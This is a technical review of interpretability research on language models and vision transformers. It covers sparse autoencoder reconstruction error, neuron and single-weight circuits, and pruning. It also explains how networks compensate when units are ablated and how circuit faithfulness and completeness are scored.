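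The reconstruction is never perfect, so the network's activation equals the sum of the active features plus an error. A correct description of every feature would still leave that error undescribed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 small. The last column below shows how much of the model's ability to predict the next token remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, where 0% is the score when their average replaces them.

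| Features in dictionary | Active at once, on average | Reconstruction error | Prediction preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 | 94.9% |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

A dictionary 128 times larger reduces the error by 58%, and the last doubling contributes very little. The percentages also make the results look better than they are, because they are measured against replacing a whole layer with its average, which is an extremely low standard. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, preferred to estimate how much training the model had in effect lost. He found that with one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted, a model usually performed no better than one trained with, by his estimate, less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

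Enlarging the dictionary also changes which features it contains. Earlier work had found that a broad feature may split into narrower ones. For example, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. Leask and colleagues found that a small dictionary can also miss features, which makes it incomplete as well as coarse. They compared a dictionary of 1,536 features with one of 768, and 657 of the 1,536 had no close match in the smaller one. Copying features of this kind into the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions. One responded to the phrase "make sure", which the smaller autoencoder had missed, and its reconstructions were clearly worse wherever the phrase occurred.

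Larger dictionaries can also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could list these six properties and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger one could list all nine combinations and use just one of them. Training favours the larger list because a common penalty adds up the strengths of the active features. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each have strength 1, the penalty is 2 for the pair and about 1.4 for a single "blue square" feature. This preference comes from the autoencoder's objective, so it would exist even if the network always handled colour and shape separately.

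To see whether such merging happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. On average, it used four such components per feature, and they explained 55% of the variation in the directions. Many features are therefore at least partly compounds, although the components leave almost half of the variation unexplained. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

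### The return to neurons

Researchers adopted autoencoders because neurons seemed hopeless to interpret, but in 2026 several groups argued that the earlier tests had been biased against neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Some sentences put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

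Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by estimated effect on the logit difference between the two verb forms and kept the top ones as a circuit. They scored the circuit on a scale where 1 is the intact model's logit difference and 0 is what remains after mean-ablating every candidate neuron. Ablating only the candidates outside the circuit should leave the score near 1 (faithfulness), and ablating only the circuit should bring it near 0 (completeness). A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both scores. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each position in the text.

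Two changes from earlier tests account for the different result. The first was to measure each neuron's own activation, the number that scales the vector it adds to the MLP's output. Earlier comparisons had treated each coordinate of that output as a neuron, but the output is the sum of all the neurons' vectors, so each coordinate mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. Using activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

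The other change was a better way to estimate each neuron's effect. The usual method averages gradients (how much a small change in an activation changes the output) over a series of steps between two inputs. Arora and colleagues instead held the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function at their values for the current input. This makes the network behave like a sum, so a single gradient is enough. The estimate ignores most interactions between units, but they used it only to select neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model. With both changes, neurons gave circuits as small and accurate as those from sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder circuits could even include the reconstruction error as a unit, although nobody knows what that error represents.

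The task is very narrow. The model chooses between two forms of one verb in sentences built from four templates, and the tests used 40 new pairs of sentences per template. Attention heads weren't among the candidates, so they ran normally and carried information about the subject to the verb. Arora and colleagues also traced a circuit for naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. In that circuit, small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from the city to the state, and changing them changed the answer. But people can't necessarily describe the neurons in a small circuit.

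In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons can be described, including those in the largest language models. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks that evidence was misread. A feature for cars had appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later use, but no later neuron reads that combination. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", since both can be strong and each may do something different. The audits suggested that about 90% of poles have one main job, with 2–4% not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

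The 90% depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata treats it as a rough guide. Many neurons seem polysemantic because they picked up offshoots of their original job during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Knowing this history makes the neuron less puzzling, but predicting when it will fire still requires the full list of offshoots.

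A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested predictions of this kind using AI agents' descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a neuron's description, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages in which the neuron fired. This comparison is easy because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied that the choice of texts matters, because much of the interest in interpretability comes from unexpected behaviour in new situations.

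Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, so two seemingly unrelated inputs lead to the same effect. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer. Facts were still distributed, since making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. But most of those neurons had to do with the fact, which shows that a distributed representation can consist of parts that people can read.

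### How many neurons a prediction needs

Even if nearly every neuron is readable, explaining the network's behaviour still requires combining them, so it matters how many are involved at once. Tigges and colleagues ablated the 92.2% of neuron activations that were weakest on each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which only some blocks of neurons run on any given token, and they ablated nothing in one block that runs on every token.

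inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended this test to 23 models and asked how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the ordinary models, where every neuron runs on every token, the share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons rose anyway, because larger models have so many more of them.

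| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

These counts are hundreds of times larger than the count for the verb agreement circuit. That circuit only had to account for one choice between two words, whereas these neurons must preserve the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary on ordinary text.

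A 2.9% rise in loss is also an average over tokens. If the loss starts at 2.0, it rises by 0.058. Predictions could be slightly worse everywhere, or they could be unchanged on 99 tokens out of 100 and much worse on the remaining one, where the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 330. Either would be acceptable in a simplified model for most uses, but the tokens that changed could include a rare harmful output.

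### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked at a smaller unit, the single weight, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. In an ordinary, or dense, network, almost every neuron connects to every number in the residual stream, so each weight contributes a tiny amount to many unrelated things. A weight-sparse transformer has nearly all its weights fixed at zero during training, and the few that remain form small circuits for some behaviours. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether each remaining weight has a short description that holds across all the text the model handles.

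Their descriptions cover when a weight matters. For each weight, they compared the model's predictions with and without it, gave a language model the places where the predictions changed most, and had it write small programs that try to identify such places. One program checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". To test a program $f$, they set the weight to zero everywhere and then restored it only where $f$ says it matters. If $L_0$ is the intact model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss after this partial restoration, then

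$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

The inverse score uses the same formula but restores the weight only where, according to $f$, it does not matter. A good description has a recovery score near 1 and an inverse score near 0.

In a made-up example, the loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. Restoring the weight only at the places the description predicts brings the loss to 2.001, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else brings the loss to 2.008, an inverse of 0.2. The description passes, because passing requires a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. A description that applies to more than half of all tokens fails automatically. The two scores add up to 1.1, but they would add up to exactly 1 if the weight's effects at different places in the text were additive.

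The table gives the share of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed. The last column uses the strictest test, which requires a good average over ten new samples of text, clearly above chance.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed on new text | Passed reliably over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
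| Dense, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense, general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories have the same architecture, so comparing them gives good evidence that sparsity helps. The weights that matter most were also easier to describe, with about a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passing the strictest test. Better descriptions might raise the rates, since the programs could check only nearby tokens and could not express conditions such as "this phrase refers to a person". Changing the language model that wrote the programs shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points on a less strict test, but did not change the order of the four models.

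Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that a weight fixed at zero needs no description, so the great majority of the sparse models' parameters are understood. This is true by number, but the nonzero weights produce all of the behaviour, and most of those did not pass.

The low figures for dense models are compatible with Goodfire's high ones, because a neuron in Pythia-70m has 512 input weights, and their combined effect may follow a simple pattern even if no single weight does. By contrast, in one digit-detecting neuron of the sparse code model, each of the nine nonzero input weights has its own description, such as numbers with one, two or three digits. For dense models, some researchers look for learned combinations of weights instead of single weights.

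### Removing connections after training

Pruning, which means training a dense network and then deleting most of its weights, takes less compute than other ways of getting a sparse network. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned 70% or 90% of the weights from vision transformers that sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and usually retrained the network briefly afterwards. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of activations that could reproduce the network's decisions about that class with all other activations held at their averages.

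The pruned networks' circuits contained about a third and a ninth as many weights as the dense network's, but only because the pruned networks had fewer weights everywhere. Their circuits included a slightly larger share of all units, 15.6% to 15.9% compared with 15.0% (roughly 11,000 units) in the dense network. The neurons also became no easier to interpret. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the neurons most important for a class distinguished it from other classes with a score of 0.85 in the dense network and 0.77 to 0.79 in two retrained pruned networks. Retraining the dense network without pruning also lowered the score to 0.77, so pruning probably didn't cause the drop.

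Zhang suspects that timing explains why weight-sparse transformers have small circuits and pruned ones do not. When the weights are sparse throughout training, the network can organise its computation around the few connections it has. Pruning removes connections after training has already organised the computation in another way. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by training the same vision transformer both ways.

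### When many units lack a short description

Missing descriptions matter least when we want to explain a single behaviour, because we only need to describe the units involved in it. If we couldn't describe 3% of neurons, about six of the 200 neurons in the circuit for verb agreement would lack descriptions, and ablating those six would show how much verb agreement depends on them.

Predicting what a model will do on any text is harder. If the 2–4% of neuron poles that Cammarata could not explain were typical of the largest Gemma 3 model, 5,700 to 11,400 of the neurons it needs for each token would have no explanation. In the sparse code model, 85% of the nonzero weights lack a reliable description. Even a complete set of descriptions of when each weight matters would not be enough to calculate the model's answer, because it would leave out which outputs each weight favours and by how much.

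The error from leaving some units undescribed depends on how their effects combine. Suppose there are 10,000 such units, each shifts a logit difference by 0.01, and their effects add. If each shift is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1. If they all have the same sign, the total is 100. On ordinary text the shifts may almost always mostly cancel, which would make predictions from the described units fairly accurate. But a guarantee has to allow for a total of 100 unless someone can show that no input it covers gives all the shifts the same sign.

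## How networks compensate when a part is removed

Much of the evidence so far comes from removing a unit and treating the drop in the output as a measure of how much the unit matters. This works only if the rest of the network behaves as before. But removing a unit changes the residual stream that later units read, so their outputs change, often making up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can make a unit that contributes a lot to an answer look unimportant when ablated.

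The name can mislead, because nothing in a transformer checks for damage. Every later unit performs its usual calculation on an unusual input.

### Measuring self-repair

If no later part of the network responded, ablating a head would lower the logit of the right token by exactly the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the part of that expected drop that doesn't happen:

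$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{drop in the logit after ablation}$$

In one example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the network has restored 0.3. This simple calculation assumes that whatever replaces the head's output has no direct effect on the logit. That is exactly true of zero ablation and usually close to true of resampling.

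Self-repair can be larger than the direct effect, in which case removing the head improves the output. It can also be negative, because later units that relied on the head for information may do worse without it, and then the logit falls by more than 0.5. The measure is a net figure, so 0.3 of repair and 0.3 of this added damage would look like no response. It also does not capture part of what early heads do, because many of them have almost no direct effect and matter only through the information they supply to later units.

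### Early findings, 2022 to 2024

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking their circuit for names in GPT-2 small. Three of its heads, the "name movers", copy the right name to the output. To look for similar heads they had missed, they ablated all three together, and the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had begun supplying the right name. In the intact network, four of these "backup name movers" closely resembled the name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

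*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later measured how much the backups matter. Removing the three name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. This is a positive interaction, like the one between two units when either is enough by itself.

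Wang and colleagues suspected that this self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero and so favours networks that don't depend on any one part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, and it shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout.

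They also found that late MLPs normally lowered the logit of the model's top-ranked token, but lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was removed. When they ablated layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained a similar kind of opposition in L10H7, a single attention head in GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the network predict another "love", because the word has just occurred. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. They call this copy suppression. When they deleted everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text remained. L10H7 and one similar head also accounted for 39% of the self-repair that followed the removal of the name movers.

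Earlier studies used narrow tasks or removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in several families of models reading ordinary text, and looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. In every family, the rest of the model compensated on average for part of the loss of many heads in the later layers. The amount varied widely between tokens, and a model could barely compensate for losing a head on one token but more than fully compensate for losing the same head on another. Rushing and Nanda concluded that this self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation or follow simple rules.

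### Normalisation

A network can partly compensate for a removed head even if no other head or neuron changes its output. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows.

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, its value is (3, 4), and the first number determines the logit of the right token. Normalisation divides by the stream's length, which is 5, so the first number becomes 3/5 = 0.6. One head supplies 1 of the 3. Ablating that head changes the stream to (2, 4) and its length to about 4.47, so the first number becomes 2/4.47 ≈ 0.447. If the divisor had stayed at 5, it would have been 2/5 = 0.4. The drop is therefore 0.153 instead of 0.2, so normalisation offsets about 24% of the effect of removing the head.

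Rushing and Nanda give a formula that separates the two things happening here. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no other part of the network responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original divisor. In the example, the first term is 0.118 × 0.6 = 0.071, the boost to the whole original value, and the second is 1.118 × (−0.2) = −0.224, the loss of the head's contribution, also rescaled. They add up to −0.153.

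The repair works only if the head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream. If the head had also contributed −1 to the second number, removing it would leave (2, 5), a longer vector than before. The first number's normalised value would then be 0.371, and the drop would be 14% larger than with a fixed divisor.

In practice, heads seem to be aligned with the residual stream when their direct effects are largest. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, had its largest direct effects. Ablating the head reduced the final normalisation's divisor on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head, in the model's last attention layer, sometimes raised the logit that the head had been supporting. Only the final normalisation could have caused this,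 since no heads or MLPs in that model read what the last attention layer writes. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest, but they treat this as a rough indication because the ratios vary so much.

### Release of units that opposed the removed one

Self-repair can also happen when a later unit was partly cancelling the removed unit's effect. Suppose a head directly adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The other 0.7 counts as self-repair, even though no unit has taken over the head's function. The direct effect of 1 is still a correct measure of what the head writes to the residual stream, but the network loses only 0.3 without it.

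In copy suppression, when the name movers write "Mary" to the residual stream, head L10H7 attends to "Mary" earlier in the sentence and lowers its logit. Removing the name movers weakens the signal that draws L10H7's attention to "Mary", so the head lowers the logit less.

Rushing and Nanda found that individual neurons also compensate for a removed attention head. In Llama-7B, one neuron in the last MLP could often offset at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect. But the neurons that responded changed from prompt to prompt, so knowing which ones compensate for a head on one prompt is little help in predicting which will on another. In Pythia-160M, on the tokens where one head was repaired the most, no neuron was among the ten most helpful more than 16% of the time.

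### Backup by other heads

When a head is removed, other heads that contributed little before contribute more. McDougall and colleagues compared these backup heads with heads that suppress copying.

| Type of head | When the name movers promote a name | Effect of attending to the name | After the name movers are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-suppressing | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit | Lowers its logit less |
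| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its logit | Raises its logit more |

Copy-suppressing heads and backup heads both help to restore the answer, but they respond to different signals. The copy-suppressing heads respond partly to the direction in the residual stream that raises the name's logit. McDougall and colleagues removed that direction from the backup heads' input, which made little difference to most of them, so some other part of the name movers' output must inhibit them.

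Rushing and Nanda propose that this other part may indicate that the job is done. When they gave backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names. This fits a broader idea called iterative inference, in which the stream holds a draft of the final answer and each layer refines it. If heads in successive layers can do the same job, the first one does it, and the next takes over if the first is missing. But this can't describe every head. Rushing and Nanda note, from informal observation, that heads which find the previous token or continue a repeated sequence don't seem to have backups.

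### How much each source contributes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured all three sources together. They wanted to know why compressing a language model, for example by storing its weights less precisely, does more harm to some models than to others. They used the same task with two names and removed "retrieval heads", which fetch the right name. They then split the result into parts that add up:

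$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and $H$ is the actual drop in the logit difference. $R$ is the release from copy-suppressing heads, $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, removing the ten most important retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Release supplied 0.32 of this and backup 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. When Gupta and colleagues removed twenty or more heads, backup was always at least twice as large as release. Normalisation never supplied more than 0.21 logits, and it made the loss slightly worse once they had removed about 140 heads.

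"Backup" has a broader meaning here than it did for Wang and colleagues. $B$ includes retrieval heads that are still in place and every MLP neuron. A neuron that used to lower the right name's logit and now lowers it less would count towards $B$, although it behaves like the opposing neuron in the made-up example above. Positive and negative changes cancel within the 0.51, so it is not an upper limit on either type of response.

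The balance between the sources varies even among closely related models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, after removing a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits from each.

| Parameters | Removed ($D$) | Release ($R$) | Backup ($B$) | Normalisation ($N$) | Actual drop ($H$) | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
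| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models favoured the right name slightly more strongly without the heads. A researcher relying on ablation would conclude that these heads were useless or harmful. The same experiment on the largest model would reveal about two thirds of their contribution. The repair came mostly from release in the smallest model and almost entirely from backup in the next one.

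The larger models can repair less without responding less. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the net change across the remaining attention heads was only 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues held the 34 heads with the largest helpful responses at their normal outputs, the drop grew from 0.58 to 0.88. The net change may be small because many heads respond in opposite directions and mostly cancel out, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

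### A standing response instead of a reserve

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, the units that appear to compensate after an ablation were already opposing the removed unit in the intact network, and the ablation merely releases them.

To test this, they needed to weaken a unit gradually instead of only deleting it. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in one detail, and asked whether each statement was true. In each model, they found one or two neurons, the "core", that accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then set the core to values between its values on the true and the false statement. The setting, or dose, $\lambda$ is 1 at the neuron's normal value, 0 halfway, and −1 at its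 value on the opposite statement.

For example, suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, a dose of 1 leaves the neuron at 6, a dose of 0 sets it to 4, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a dose of −2, which is well below its value on the false statement. If the neuron's average over many statements is 5, mean ablation is a dose of 0.5. The same kind of ablation therefore disturbs the network by different amounts on different inputs.

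At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit contributed to the verdict. The contributions were close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant "own" is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma$ is how strongly that contribution depends on the core. For one neuron in the model Gemma-2-9B, the fitted values for true statements are −0.33 for "own" and −0.73 for $\gamma$. The neuron lowers the score of the right verdict by 1.06 when the core is normal and by 0.33 when it is neutral, and raises the score by 0.40 when the core has its opposite value. The neuron's response changes gradually throughout, but someone who saw only the two ends would conclude that a backup had switched on.

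Ahmad and colleagues studied 81 directions, mostly single neurons, that the core could influence, and 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which makes them "counterweights" to the core, and the other 16 passed the core's signal on. Lines fitted to three doses predicted two further doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Directions whose input weights lined up with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, so it may be possible to guess from the weights alone where compensation will occur, before removing anything.

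The straight-line result has limits. A slightly curved line predicted the two extra doses considerably better, and the responses levelled off outside the range from −1 to 1. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the 81 directions for outputs that promote or suppress words to do with truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights among all units could be quite different. The experiment does show that these units respond to small disturbances as well as large ones, so they are not active only when another part fails.

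The same test on the circuit for names in GPT-2 small used two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads that could respond followed the line, all as counterweights. These seven included several of the documented backup heads. L10H7 had the steepest slope, about seven times the next steepest.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Gupta and colleagues found that backup supplied more of the repair than release did in GPT-2 XL, while Ahmad and colleagues say that apparent backup is itself a kind of release. Gupta and colleagues classify responses by which units respond, whereas Ahmad and colleagues classify them by how a unit's contribution changes with the dose.

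A head can be both a backup and a counterweight. Suppose its own contribution is 0.3 and its slope is −0.2. It then adds 0.1 to the right answer's logit in the intact network and 0.3 when the core is neutral. Gupta and colleagues would record the difference of 0.2 as backup, and Ahmad and colleagues would call the head a counterweight. The head doesn't lower the right answer's logit at any dose, so "opposition" here means only that it contributes less when the core is active.

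The measurements are therefore compatible, but neither study establishes the other's main claim. Gupta and colleagues did not vary the dose when they ablated GPT-2 XL, so the 0.51 logits of backup could come from gradual responses, abrupt ones or both. Ahmad and colleagues did not add up the whole network's response, so their 68 directions might account for most or little of the repair.

Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that a head's response depends on the route by which a removal affects it. In the Pythia models, they removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input to selected later heads, while the rest of the network still received it. The copy-suppressing heads responded, but the backup heads hardly changed. The backup heads did respond when the output was removed from the whole network, so they probably react to changes that reach them through other units.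 A slope can summarise the effect of such a chain, but it doesn't explain the steps within it. In GPT-2 small, the one head with a clearly curved response depended on L10H7, and its response became almost straight once Ahmad and colleagues controlled L10H7 as well.

The figures for normalisation also differ, but they aren't directly comparable. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that it explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, while it accounts for about 14% of the repair in GPT-2 XL and, by Rushing and Nanda's estimate, 30% of a head's direct effect. The 4.5% is a share of the change in particular units. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, a unit that contributes 0.5 gains 0.01, which is negligible beside a response of 0.5, whereas a total logit of 15 gains 0.3, which could be most of what a single head supplied. Ahmad and colleagues also replaced the core's activation with another natural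 value instead of deleting it, which doesn't necessarily shorten the stream and so shrink the divisor.

A standing response would make a network's behaviour easier to predict than a hidden reserve would, because one slope would cover a whole range of disturbances. So far this holds only for averages over two tasks with matched pairs of inputs. In ordinary text, a sentence usually has no natural partner, so the dose isn't defined. Rushing and Nanda also found that the repair of a head varied a lot from token to token in ordinary text.

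### Inferring importance from ablation

Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is often harmless when the goal is only to decide which units belong in a circuit. A few units usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if repair hides half of their effect. This reasoning fails when repair is nearly complete, as with the name movers, or when a borderline unit is repaired more than its neighbours.

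Backups are harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish them. They instead ablate each head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much larger the effect is without them. This method ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact network and 50% for chance.

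This takes two ablations for each of 141 heads, far fewer than testing every subset. But the researcher must already know which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues started with other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the documented backups ranked no better than chance. Compensation can also keep researchers from finding the primary heads, in which case the method can't be used.

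A large ablation effect can also mislead, because a network may be sensitive to any disturbance at that point. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, another way of passing information along a sequence. They removed each block by replacing its output with the average output, then compared the damage with that from a scrambled change of the same size, unrelated to what the block had computed. In the smallest model, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the scrambled change lowered it by almost exactly as much. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the scrambled change did, so the comparison can detect a block whose content matters.

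The Mamba and attention blocks were still useful, however. Removing all blocks of one type reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Accuracy can exaggerate such interactions, as with the flipped answers about colours. But scrambled changes to the same groups compounded far less, which suggests that when one block was removed, the others in its group compensated.

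All of this assumes that the ablation removes the intended unit. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that failed to do this. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers at every position. The layer places these side by side and multiplies all 768 by a matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. Removing a head requires zeroing its 64 numbers before that multiplication. The code zeroed 64 numbers afterwards, when each already mixed contributions from all 12 heads.

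Huang compared the faulty ablation method with the correct one on a task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had almost no correlation (0.057), and none of the five most important heads were the same. The faulty method still changed the model's output, so a researcher could not have spotted the mistake from its results.

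With the correct method, removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.41 on new examples, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads, a difference far too large to be chance. But removing these heads also hurt the model on simple arithmetic, and in a larger repeat of the experiment, Huang found no reliable evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic.

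## Whether an assembled explanation matches the network's own computation

Researchers can also use ablation to test a whole circuit, as they did for verb agreement. But a circuit can pass such tests and still work differently from the network it came from.

### Two scores for a circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, defined the faithfulness and completeness scores that Arora and colleagues later used for verb agreement. Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the units in circuit $C$ run normally and every other candidate unit stays at its average value. $M$ is the whole network, $M \setminus C$ is the network without the circuit, and $\varnothing$ means that no candidate unit runs normally. Then

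$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, completeness. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour the rest of the network can produce without the circuit, so a lower score is better, which makes the name confusing.

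Suppose a network's logit difference averages 3.0 and falls to 0.5 when all the candidate units are ablated. The circuit alone gives 2.6, and the network without the circuit gives 0.8. Faithfulness is then (2.6 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.84, and completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.12.

Both scores are necessary because a circuit can leave out a backup. If either unit A or unit B alone is enough to produce the output, a circuit containing only A has a faithfulness of 1. But the rest of the network can still produce the output using B, so completeness is also 1, which reveals the omission.

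Published circuits vary a lot. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), an 11-neuron circuit that leads a language model to predict the word "eat" scored 0.95 and 0.2. Marks and colleagues reduced a circuit for verb agreement to 86 units so that they could label it by hand. Its faithfulness was 0.21, meaning that it reproduced about a fifth of the behaviour.

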